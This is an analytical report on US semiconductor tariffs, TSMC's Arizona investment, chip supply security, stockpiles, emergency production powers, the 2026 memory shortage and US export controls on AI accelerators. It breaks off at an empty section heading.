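The United States imposes tariffs on imported chips under two main laws. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices. Both became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law.

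Chinese chips already faced a 50% duty from an earlier Section 301 case when the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs such cases, added a second duty in December 2025. The new duty starts at 0% and will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate not yet announced, according to *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. The delay gives buyers 18 months to find other suppliers, but they cannot tell how much switching would save them until they know the rate.

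The first Section 232 duty on chips took effect on 15 January 2026. Thompson Hine reported that the 25% duty covers what Trump's proclamation called "a very narrow category of semiconductors". *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that it applies only to advanced logic chips within certain ranges of computing performance and memory speed, and to equipment containing them. The duty exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies, consumer electronics and civilian industry.

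The duty therefore applies to few of the accelerators that stay in the United States. It does apply to chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers, such as the Nvidia H200 accelerators that Washington agreed to let China buy. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that importers paid little or none of the duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. In its present form, the duty gives American cloud companies almost no reason to prefer chips made in Arizona.

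A broader second phase was supposed to follow. The Commerce Department had until 1 July to report on the data-centre market, so that Trump could decide whether to keep the exemption, but by late August it had not published the report. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the principle behind the next duties was "if you build here, you don't pay". Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026) adds that officials were considering duties on laptops, game consoles and servers, as well as separate rates and quotas for each country.

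Lee reports that on 4 December Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that did not build in the United States. A 300% duty would raise the price of a $100 chip to $400. Trump had mentioned the same figure for chips in August 2025, but no such duty had followed.

The threat of a tariff can move investment even if the tariff never takes effect, but only if companies believe the threat. They have reasons to doubt it. The government exempted data centres because it wants them built, and higher chip prices would discourage construction. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, while a fab started now would probably open between late 2029 and 2031. But a chipmaker that ignores the threat risks losing American sales to a rival that has built a fab in the United States.

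### Would the Section 301 duties cover chips?

On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed duties on goods from 14 economies that it accused of building more manufacturing capacity than their markets need. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) reports ceilings of 15% for South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and the EU. China's rate could reach 40% if its trade truce with the United States breaks down. The duties would not take effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027.

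Reports differ on what the proposal means for chipmakers. Lee presents it as pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix, because USTR criticised South Korea's memory industry and mentioned duties of up to 25% on Korean products. But USTR can criticise an industry without taxing its goods, and 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that the official notice expressly excludes semiconductors, along with cars, steel and other products subject to Section 232. For Taiwan, SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* (2026) lists semiconductors, computers and servers among the planned exemptions.

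The proposed duties would therefore almost certainly not apply to chips, at least at first. USTR could change the exclusion before it makes a final decision. The duties could also affect chipmakers indirectly by raising the price of other goods they need for their American factories.

The proposed US tariff over excess capacity would add little to the duties on South Korea's other goods. Many already face a 12.5% duty that the United States introduced in July over forced labour, so the new tariff could add at most 2.5 percentage points under the agreed 15% ceiling, according to Yonhap's *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

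| Duty | Rate | Chips covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301, older China case | 50% | Chinese chips | In force |
| Section 301, China chip case | 0% until June 2027 | Chinese chips | In force at 0% |
| Section 232, first phase | 25% | A few advanced chips, with wide exemptions | In force |
| Section 232, second phase | Undecided | Possibly most chips and products containing them | Not in force |
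| Section 301, excess capacity | Up to 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU | Apparently none | Proposed |

The charge of excess capacity fits some chips much better than others. USTR noted that two Korean companies hold over 70% of the DRAM market, but a concentrated industry can still produce too little, and memory buyers in 2026 badly needed more. The US-Taiwan Business Council (2026) told USTR that Taiwan had no idle capacity and produced only what customers ordered. The council represents companies that trade with Taiwan, but TSMC's full production lines support its claim. Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security, argued, using mature chips as their example, that China's excess capacity differed in scale from other countries'. They recommended combining tariffs on China with binding agreements between the United States and its partners to create a market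 large enough to support other suppliers.

### Why TSMC pledged $265 billion

TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona four times.

| Date | Total pledged | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | The first Trump administration had urged TSMC to build in the US |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Congress had passed the CHIPS Act in July |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | The US offered grants of $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion |
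| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump was threatening tariffs on chips |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | The US and Taiwan had reached a trade agreement, and AI demand had filled TSMC's lines |

TSMC and the White House give different totals for the company's investment in Arizona. At a groundbreaking ceremony with Trump on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced an additional $100 billion, which Trump said brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then said that Wei had meant the $100 billion it announced in July and that its official figure was still $265 billion, but the White House repeated the higher number, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

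Grants can explain only the early pledges. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of the $65 billion it had pledged by 2024 but is only 2.5% of the $265 billion it has now pledged, and the last two increases came with no new grant. The tax credit matters more because it grows with the investment. The ceremony in December took place less than four weeks before the credit's deadline for starting construction, so the deadline may have influenced the timing.

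The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest increase in investment to the January 2026 agreement with Taiwan. In that agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and the U.S. government promised them better treatment under Section 232. While a company is building a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times capacity.

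For example, a company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free during construction, but only 30,000 afterwards. To keep importing 50,000 duty-free, it would have to start another American fab. The arrangement rewards continued building, but only if the duty the company avoids is large. Since the present duty exempts most accelerators, the agreement is valuable to TSMC mainly as protection against the threatened second phase.

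The two governments have put only some of their commitments into effect. In May 2026 the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published tariff changes implementing the January memorandum. According to the notice, a wider trade agreement signed in February had not yet entered into force.

Zafar (2026), in *TSMC Stacks its US Pledge to $265 Billion Amidst AI Chip Demand*, links the July increase to orders for AI chips. Demand must be a large part of the explanation, because neither tariffs nor subsidies would persuade TSMC to build fabs it expected to stand empty. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where American tax credits do not apply. But demand does not explain why TSMC chose Arizona for 12 facilities when it could build more cheaply in Taiwan.

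Most likely, demand determined how much TSMC wanted to expand, while American policy and customers' wish for a second location determined how much of that expansion went to Arizona. Subsidies probably mattered most for the first fabs and the tariff threat for the later pledges. Nobody can measure each factor's effect precisely, because AI demand, the tax credit and the tariff threats all grew within about 18 months. TSMC has given no firm date for the last $100 billion, so it could build more slowly if orders weaken or the tariff threat fades.

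### What an American chip costs, and who pays

BCG estimated in 2020 that an American fab would cost about 30% more to build and run over ten years than one in Taiwan or South Korea. It attributed 40–70% of the gap to larger government incentives abroad. Part of the American subsidy for fabs therefore only offsets the subsidies Asian governments were already providing.

More recent figures for TSMC's Arizona fab are lower. In 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona would cost AMD between 5% and 20% more. TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer there costs under 10% more, because the machines cost much the same everywhere and wages are a small part of the total. Su's figure is based on the price AMD pays after subsidies, while BCG compared the costs of owning a fab over ten years, so the two are not directly comparable.

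Making wafers in the United States adds little to the price of an accelerator. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 50 working processors, or $400 each. If manufacturing in Arizona raises the wafer's cost by 20%, each processor costs $80 more, which is about 0.3% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. A 25% duty on the finished accelerator would be $7,500, over 90 times as much. Duties this large are unnecessary to offset the higher cost of American wafers, and until customers can buy enough American chips, they mostly raise the price of compute.

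A maker of cheap, mature chips with a 10% profit margin cannot absorb costs that are 20% higher, and its customers may refuse to pay more when Chinese suppliers are cutting prices. The government may therefore have to continue subsidies or guaranteed orders for as long as it wants the fab to stay open.

Several groups share the cost of American chip production. Taxpayers fund the grants and the tax credit, customers like AMD pay higher prices, and TSMC's shareholders accept lower profits. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, which was about 60% in 2025, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later.

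Buyers pay most of the cost of tariffs. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American importers paid almost the whole cost of the tariffs imposed in 2018, because foreign sellers hardly lowered their prices. Suppliers of accelerators and memory had even less reason to cut prices in 2026 because they could already sell everything they made.

If the 25% duty had applied to all the computer imports that Hsiao counted, and the volume had stayed the same, buyers would have paid $35.8 billion in six months. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies, estimated that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. Stan reports that the association's analysis has companies cancelling, delaying or moving about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity. The association's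 members would have to pay the duty, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The duty itself would be a transfer from data-centre owners to the Treasury. The loss to the economy depends on how many data centres companies would not build, which is much harder to predict.

### Is a fab safer if its suppliers are abroad?

A new fab in Arizona protects American buyers against the loss of a fab in Taiwan, but not against the loss of anything that both fabs need. Whether it improves security depends on how quickly companies could replace the missing stages of production.

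Packaging is the clearest example, because Taiwan packages most of the advanced chips that TSMC makes in Arizona. Suppose a crisis cut off supply from Taiwan, and replacing its fabs would take five years and replacing its packaging plants two. The Arizona fabs could not deliver any accelerators when the crisis began, but they would cut American accelerator designers' wait for new supply from five years to two. Arizona could store finished wafers in the meantime. Once enough packaging plants opened in Arizona, the two-year wait would disappear as well.

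The next dollar of subsidy may therefore buy more security if it goes to packaging rather than another fab. Lee reports that SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory and plans to start mass production there in the second half of 2029. But SK Hynix has no American fab for the memory chips that go into the stacks, so the plant will depend on Korean wafers, just as TSMC's Arizona fabs depend on Taiwanese packaging. The plant will help if a packaging plant in South Korea is disrupted, but not if a war stops shipments from the country.

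In the short run, access to foreign machines matters less than access to chemicals, because a fab can keep using the machines it has, while its chemicals run out sooner. A fab that loses its only source of a chemical will stand idle wherever it is. A government that has spent billions on building a fab could prevent this much more cheaply by making sure that the fab holds a larger stock of the chemical or has already tested a second supplier.

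## Stockpiles, monitoring and emergency powers

A new fab takes years to build, so it cannot help in a crisis that has already begun. Until new supply arrives, a country has to use its stocks, reallocate the remaining chips or find substitutes. The last three times in the table are SNV estimates.

| Measure | Time before it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing stocks | Days | The stock runs out |
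| Redirecting finished chips | Days or weeks | Another buyer goes without |
| Putting an order first in a fab | Four to six months | Nobody can speed up the process |
| Approving a new chemical supplier | Often over a year | Fabs fear lower yields |
| Expanding an existing fab | About 18 months | Machines are slow to arrive |

### What is worth storing

The yearly cost of a stock is roughly

value of the stock × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + storage costs.

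At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 million stock of a metal that keeps its value costs $5 million a year to hold, plus storage. Accelerators cost far more to hold because they lose value as newer ones improve. If new ones offer 40% more computing per dollar each year, a $100 million stock loses about $29 million in the first year and is worth about $36 million after three years.

| | Helium | Gallium | Mature chips | AI accelerators |
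|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long it keeps | Weeks or months as a liquid, decades underground | Many years | Years, if dry | Years |
| Loss of value | Liquid boils away | Little, apart from price swings | Sudden, when a product's design changes | Fast and continuous |
| Substitutes | Few other gases, but any supplier's helium will do if pure enough | Silicon in some uses, few in military radar | Often none without new tests | Other designs, after software changes |
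| Most suitable holder | Gas companies, or a government with underground storage | Governments or manufacturers | Companies that use the chips | Data-centre owners |

Gallium is the easiest of the four to store. American manufacturers use roughly 20 tonnes a year, so even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost only about $20 million. The stockpile would help only if somebody outside China could refine the metal to the required purity and turn it into wafers.

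Mature chips are cheap too, but a government would have to guess which ones to buy. SNV points out that carmakers use different chips from one another, and even from one of their own models to the next. A carmaker knows which chips it needs and can use up old stock before it changes a design. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. This helped it keep producing longer than many rivals in 2021, although it too had to cut production that September.

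Large stockpiles of accelerators make little sense, because existing data centres would keep running if new deliveries stopped and would need only a modest supply of spares to cover breakdowns. A government that wants compute in an emergency could instead pay cloud companies for the right to take over some of their machines, which would do useful work until the government needed them.

### Existing public stocks

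By 1995 the United States government's underground helium reserve in Texas held about a billion cubic metres, more than five years of world output at the 2024 rate, and was $1.4 billion in debt. The government then sold most of the gas. Congress ordered it to privatise the reserve in 2013, and the government completed the sale of the federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

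A much smaller reserve could have softened the helium shock of 2026. Thirty million cubic metres would have replaced Qatar's output for almost six months, if the reserve's owner could purify and ship the gas fast enough. At the 2025 price of purified helium, that volume would have cost about $360 million.

On 23 October 2026 the US Energy Department named helium its 20th critical material. St. John explains that helium producers will have access to more federal financing and that the government will watch the market more closely. The listing does not create a new reserve. The United States is already the world's largest helium producer, though Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the administration was freeing America from reliance on foreign critical materials. The listing could help American allies more than American fabs if it leads to more exports.

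Public stocks of the other three goods are small or hard to measure. When China restricted gallium in 2023, the Pentagon said it had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium. Japan has long aimed to store about 60 days' consumption of rare metals. For chips, SNV found mostly plans, such as Spain's plan for a national reserve of critical supplies that would include semiconductors.

### Why supply chains are hard to map

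To map a supply chain, analysts start with a product, list the companies that supply its parts, and then ask those companies for their suppliers. If each company has 100 suppliers, the second step produces up to 10,000 names. Customs records and company filings fill some gaps, but they rarely show how much stock a fab holds or how quickly it could switch suppliers.

Companies often don't know who supplies their suppliers. They also have reasons to keep secret what they do know. A foundry's customer list and production plans would help its rivals, and a buyer that reveals it has five days of stock left can expect its supplier to ask for a higher price. Contracts may also forbid disclosure.

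In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that the government could compel answers from companies that did not cooperate. More than 150 companies and other organisations replied. TSMC and other Asian chipmakers withheld data about individual customers.

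The department published its findings in January 2022. Chip users' median stock of the most important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, while median demand had risen by 17%. Fabs were running at over 90% of capacity, and respondents most often named a lack of wafer production as the bottleneck. The replies showed that chip users would have little time to react to another accident and that most fabs had little spare capacity for the government to redirect. But the findings came more than a year after the shortage began, and without customer data officials could not tell which factory was about to run out of which chip.

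### Scoring risks from public documents

Europe's Industrial Alliance on Processors and Semiconductor Technologies brings together chip companies, governments and the European Commission. It keeps a matrix that compares the likely impact of each risk or opportunity with the resources needed to deal with it. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, propose filling this matrix automatically. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract 76,207 risks and opportunities from the public documents of Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. Each one receives

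score = category weight × recency weight × event factor.

The category weight ranges from 0.8 for local problems to 1.4 for those that spread along the supply chain. The recency weight falls by about 10% for each year since the latest source. The event factor is 1 + 0.3 × ln(1 + E), where E is the total score of related past events, such as American export restrictions on China. For the 100 highest-scoring risks and opportunities at each company, GPT-4o then rates relevance to chipmaking and to Europe from 1 to 10. These ratings raise the score by up to 50% or lower it by up to 40%.

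Suppose a geopolitical risk has a weight of 1.4, a source from the previous year (a factor of 0.90) and related events with a total score of 3.82 (a factor of 1.47). Multiplying the weight by the two factors gives the risk a score of about 1.9. Relevance ratings of 9 and 7 raise it by 30% to 2.4. If the researchers had given geopolitical risks the lowest weight, 0.8, the final score would have been 1.4.

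The choice of weights therefore matters a lot. Salkić and colleagues set them with the help of industry experts and gave geopolitical risks the highest weight. Their finding that trade restrictions are the main risk shared by all five companies partly reflects that weighting.

To test the method, the researchers had a second language model check 500 of the extracted risks and opportunities. It rated 76% fully valid and 92.6% at least partly valid. One industry expert per company also ranked ten risks and ten opportunities. The correlation between the experts' rankings and the researchers' own averaged 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

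This is weak validation. The experts chose from the system's own top 100 and could see its scores, so their rankings were not independent. For risks, the correlation was 0.97 at Infineon, where several of the researchers work, but between 0.24 and 0.59 at the other four companies. With only ten risks to rank, chance could easily produce correlations that low. Nobody tested how many real risks the system missed or whether it could predict a shortage. The system uses only what companies publish, so it can't find the stock levels and customer lists they keep secret. It could help officials decide which questions to ask, but it can't show how long a fab could keep running without a supplier.

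### The US Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Title III funds loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title I can work faster, because it lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first. To use this power, the president need only consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To control the general distribution of a material to civilian buyers, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market.

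US administrations have interpreted national defence broadly, using the Defense Production Act for vaccines and even baby formula. In 2026 the Trump administration invoked it for munitions (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*) and gave the Energy Department power to allocate contracts for energy needs (Federation of American Scientists, *Trump's DPA Play*). In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. That criticism applies more to Title III, which spends public money, than to a short-lived order that gives hospitals priority.

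The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* notes that President Biden invoked the Act to boost domestic semiconductor production. A weapons manufacturer with a priority contract also passes that priority on to its suppliers, including chipmakers.

The Defense Production Act gives a buyer priority over other customers but does not lower the price. The power to control prices lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act itself lapsed in October and November 2025, and most of its powers were set to expire again on 30 September 2026. By August a House committee had voted 41–0 for a five-year extension, but the Senate had no matching bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the provisions that the expiry clause does not cover. One of them provides for voluntary agreements, under which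 competing companies can coordinate supply with government approval.

The U.S. House bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president would have to declare an emergency before using such orders in an ordinary chip shortage. The bill would also limit control of general civilian distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days.

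### Europe's crisis powers

The European Chips Act of 2023 lets EU governments declare a crisis stage, on a proposal from the Commission, when serious disruptions cause chip shortages that would badly harm critical sectors such as health care, energy or defence. The crisis stage can initially last up to 12 months. While it is in force, the Commission can demand information from companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and require certain fabs to fill priority orders.

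The duty to fill priority orders falls mainly on fabs that accepted it in return for public support or special legal status. When the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025, the Commission had approved aid for only four such projects. The auditors found that the emergency powers were not yet ready to use. The EU did not declare a crisis when Nexperia's deliveries from China stopped that October. Priority orders to European fabs would have helped little, because the missing step was packaging in China.

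SNV analysed the 2022 draft and concluded that none of the proposed tools would generally work. Designs are tied to one fab's process, fabs are often full during a shortage, and an order to a fab may not bind the company that packages its chips. These objections are strongest for custom chips. SNV thought shared reserves and joint purchasing were less likely to fail for gases, chemicals and wafers, which many fabs use. Memory chips, which SNV did not treat separately, are more standardised than most chips in cars, so priority orders have a better chance in a memory shortage.

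### The memory shortage of 2026 as a test

杨's *要求内存增产！美国行业团体致函特朗普政府，敦促应对AI引发的存储芯片供应危机* reports that in April 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked the Commerce Department to put domestic memory chip needs first and make sure carmakers had enough. On 3 June nine trade groups representing carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others wrote to the Treasury and Commerce departments. According to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn US Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026), they blamed AI data centres for taking an enormous share of memory capacity and warned of risks to the supply of cars and medical devices. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trade groups warn US gov't of strain in chip supply* adds that federal contractors were struggling to meet their obligations. The groups asked for more capacity in the United States and allied countries, and wanted the government to ensure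 that memory chips reached every part of the market.

The chip industry opposed stronger measures. In a letter of 1 July, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), the trade association SEMI warned against interventions that distort prices or decisions about capacity. It asked instead for a longer tax credit for fabs and lighter regulation. SEMI's members include memory makers that were profiting from high prices, but the letter also made a useful short-term proposal to speed up approval of medical devices that use newer, more readily available memory.

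The US administration concentrated on new factories. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, pressed Samsung and SK Hynix to make memory chips in the United States, but new factories could not add to supply for years. The administration apparently did not use priority orders for civilian memory.

Some carmakers secured their own supply. Micron signed long-term memory supply agreements with General Motors (Evertiq, *Micron and General Motors sign long-term memory supply agreement*, 2026) and Ford (Hsiao, *Micron, Ford sign long-term memory supply agreement*, 2026). By mid-July, seven of Micron's 16 customers with such agreements were in the car industry (Han, *Micron SCA covers 7 auto customers, boosts supply chain*, 2026). These deals reduced the need for government priority, at least for large companies.

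### Who would have gone without

If a car needs 16 gigabytes of memory and an AI server needs 2,000, the memory for a million cars would equip 8,000 servers. But giving carmakers priority would not necessarily take memory from AI companies. Unless the government specified who should lose supply, a manufacturer would probably cut deliveries to its least profitable customers or those without contracts. Suppose it makes 100 units of memory and has promised 50 to cloud companies. If a priority order takes five of the other 50, makers of cheap phones and small servers would lose 10% of their supply, and AI data centres would still get their full amount.

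An American order would also cover only part of the market. Micron is the only company that makes memory wafers in the United States, and an order to Samsung's or SK Hynix's fabs in South Korea would need their government's cooperation.

AEI's *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* argues that scarce memory goes to AI companies because they have more money than carmakers, medical device makers and defence contractors. But price is less of an obstacle for makers of expensive products that need little memory. If a $20,000 ventilator contains $50 of memory, tripling the price of that memory adds only $100 to its cost, so the manufacturer can afford to outbid a data centre for the few chips it needs. It may still run short because suppliers have stopped making an old type of memory or won't take small orders.

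A narrow priority order for hospitals could therefore be worthwhile, since it would displace very little other production. Faster approval of newer memory would displace even less per device, because manufacturers could use chips that are easier to obtain. The case for giving carmakers priority is weaker, because they need more memory, can pay for it and are large enough to sign long-term contracts, as General Motors and Ford did.

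### Hoarding and smaller private stocks

Public help can discourage companies from preparing. Suppose a carmaker normally keeps 60 days of chips in stock. If the government promises it another 30 days' worth at the usual price, the carmaker may cut its own stock to 30. The country then has no more chips in reserve than before, but taxpayers are paying for half of them.

Governments can reduce this effect by charging more for emergency supplies and helping only companies that have prepared. SNV recommends making companies prove they did everything they could to avoid running short before they receive any help, and limiting help to vital uses such as the armed forces, medical devices and energy. A simple rule would require a minimum private stock, with exceptions for companies too small to afford one.

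Stockpiling can become hoarding when a government buys at the wrong time. A government that buys 5% of a year's output within three months takes 20% of that quarter's supply. Doing this in mid-2026 would have made the memory shortage worse. Buying during a glut would instead support manufacturers when they were most likely to cut investment.

Priority orders can also cause hoarding. A company that expects to lose its place in the queue will order early, and one with priority may ask for more than it needs. Schadlow writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that President Truman described the original act as a way to prevent the hoarding of essential materials. Officials can guard against hoarding by limiting a company's priority orders to the amount it has recently used and by checking its stocks. But hoarding is hard to tell from prudence, as with the cloud companies that bought memory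 for 2027.

Governments can also hoard supplies at each other's expense. Russia restricted helium exports in April 2026 to protect its own users, three months before China's temporary ban. SNV expected the United States and Japan to retaliate if Europe restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Releasing stockpiled goods avoids this problem because it adds to supply without taking anything from foreign buyers.

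## How export controls affect the security of supply

Russia and China limited helium exports in 2026 to keep a scarce gas for their own users, whereas the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to leave China with less compute. The US controls still affect the security of American supply, because they influence where companies build fabs, who buys American machines and when China uses its own leverage.

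### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It rates AI accelerators by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

A data-centre chip needs a US licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also limits TPP per square millimetre, so that designers can't avoid the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Other rules cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines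 and software that advanced fabs need.

American law can apply to goods that never enter the United States. For most goods, one test requires a foreign company to get a licence to sell to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value. A $100 million Dutch machine with $20 million of such parts would not need a licence under this test.

The foreign direct product rule can cover even a foreign good with no American parts, if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in its factory was made with such technology. Advanced fabs everywhere use American machines, so a chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence. The same applies to HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS exempts chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands from part of this rule because both countries have similar controls.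 The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced accelerators, for machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, and for Americans who help those fabs |
| October 2023 | BIS adds chips that Nvidia had modified to stay within the first limits |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM, more machines and more foreign-made goods |
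| January 2025 | BIS makes foundries and packagers check their customers, and issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators |
| April–July 2025 | Washington halts sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allows them again |
| September–November 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule and suspends it six weeks later |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington agrees to license H200 sales case by case, and annual licences replace standing permissions for foreign-owned fabs in China |
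| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to accelerators and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The next large expansion was BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says the expansion was meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry. BIS tightened the duties of foundries the following month, after chips that TSMC had made for another customer were found in a Huawei accelerator.

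US export control policy has changed direction. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed its halt on H20 sales after three months. The Affiliates Rule, which had threatened Nexperia, was due to return in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until 10 January 2027.

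The latest American restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly cover rented compute. Chinese companies could use foreign data centres to access accelerators that they could not import. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

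Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, nearly three times that number. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as a unit. A Chinese company might therefore still rent smaller amounts of compute from unconnected data centres, though this would suit running models better than training a large one.

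The rule also requires licences for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centres that already provide Chinese customers with significant compute have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### Compute and the best models

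The security argument for these controls requires four claims to be true: more compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes a country more powerful, the controls leave China with less compute, and the benefit of the resulting delay outweighs the harms of the controls.

There is strong evidence that compute matters to AI developers, who use it to train larger models, test ideas and let finished models reason for longer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's models then came close to the best American ones with much less compute than many people had thought necessary, which shows that good methods can partly make up for missing chips. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success is weak evidence of how it would have done without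 them.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a rival has R times less compute than the leader but learns of new methods just as quickly. If effective compute, meaning the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows g-fold each year for both, the rival trails by

delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g.

Epoch AI's figures imply that hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers there and at MIT estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined annual growth factor, g, of about 7. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would then be about ten months behind, and halving its compute again would add only four months.

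The actual gap has been similar. In Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters in early 2025, about 75% of the computing performance was in the United States and 15% was in China, a fivefold difference. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The match may be partly coincidence, since the cluster data were incomplete and Chinese developers also rent foreign compute and study American models.

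Countries differ in how many copies of a model they can run, as well as in how good their best models are. A country with five times as much compute as another can run about five times as many copies of a similar model, and shared improvements in methods do not close that gap. This matters more as AI agents take on research and office work, because their output depends on how many a country can run.

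### From AI to national power

BIS bases its November rule on the danger that China's armed forces and intelligence services will use advanced AI for weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer systems and disinformation. An AI lead of several months could matter a lot in cyber conflict, where an attacker with a better model may find a flaw before the defenders do. It matters less for a drone's guidance system, which may run a small model on a cheap chip.

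The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shifted power more towards the countries that spread them most widely through their economies than towards those that invented them first. If AI follows this pattern, China could gain more from putting slightly older models into every factory than the United States gains from having the best model. Ding's argument weakens the case for controls meant only to slow the training of the most advanced models. But widespread use also takes a lot of compute, so limiting China's total supply could still reduce its power.

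### How much compute China has lost

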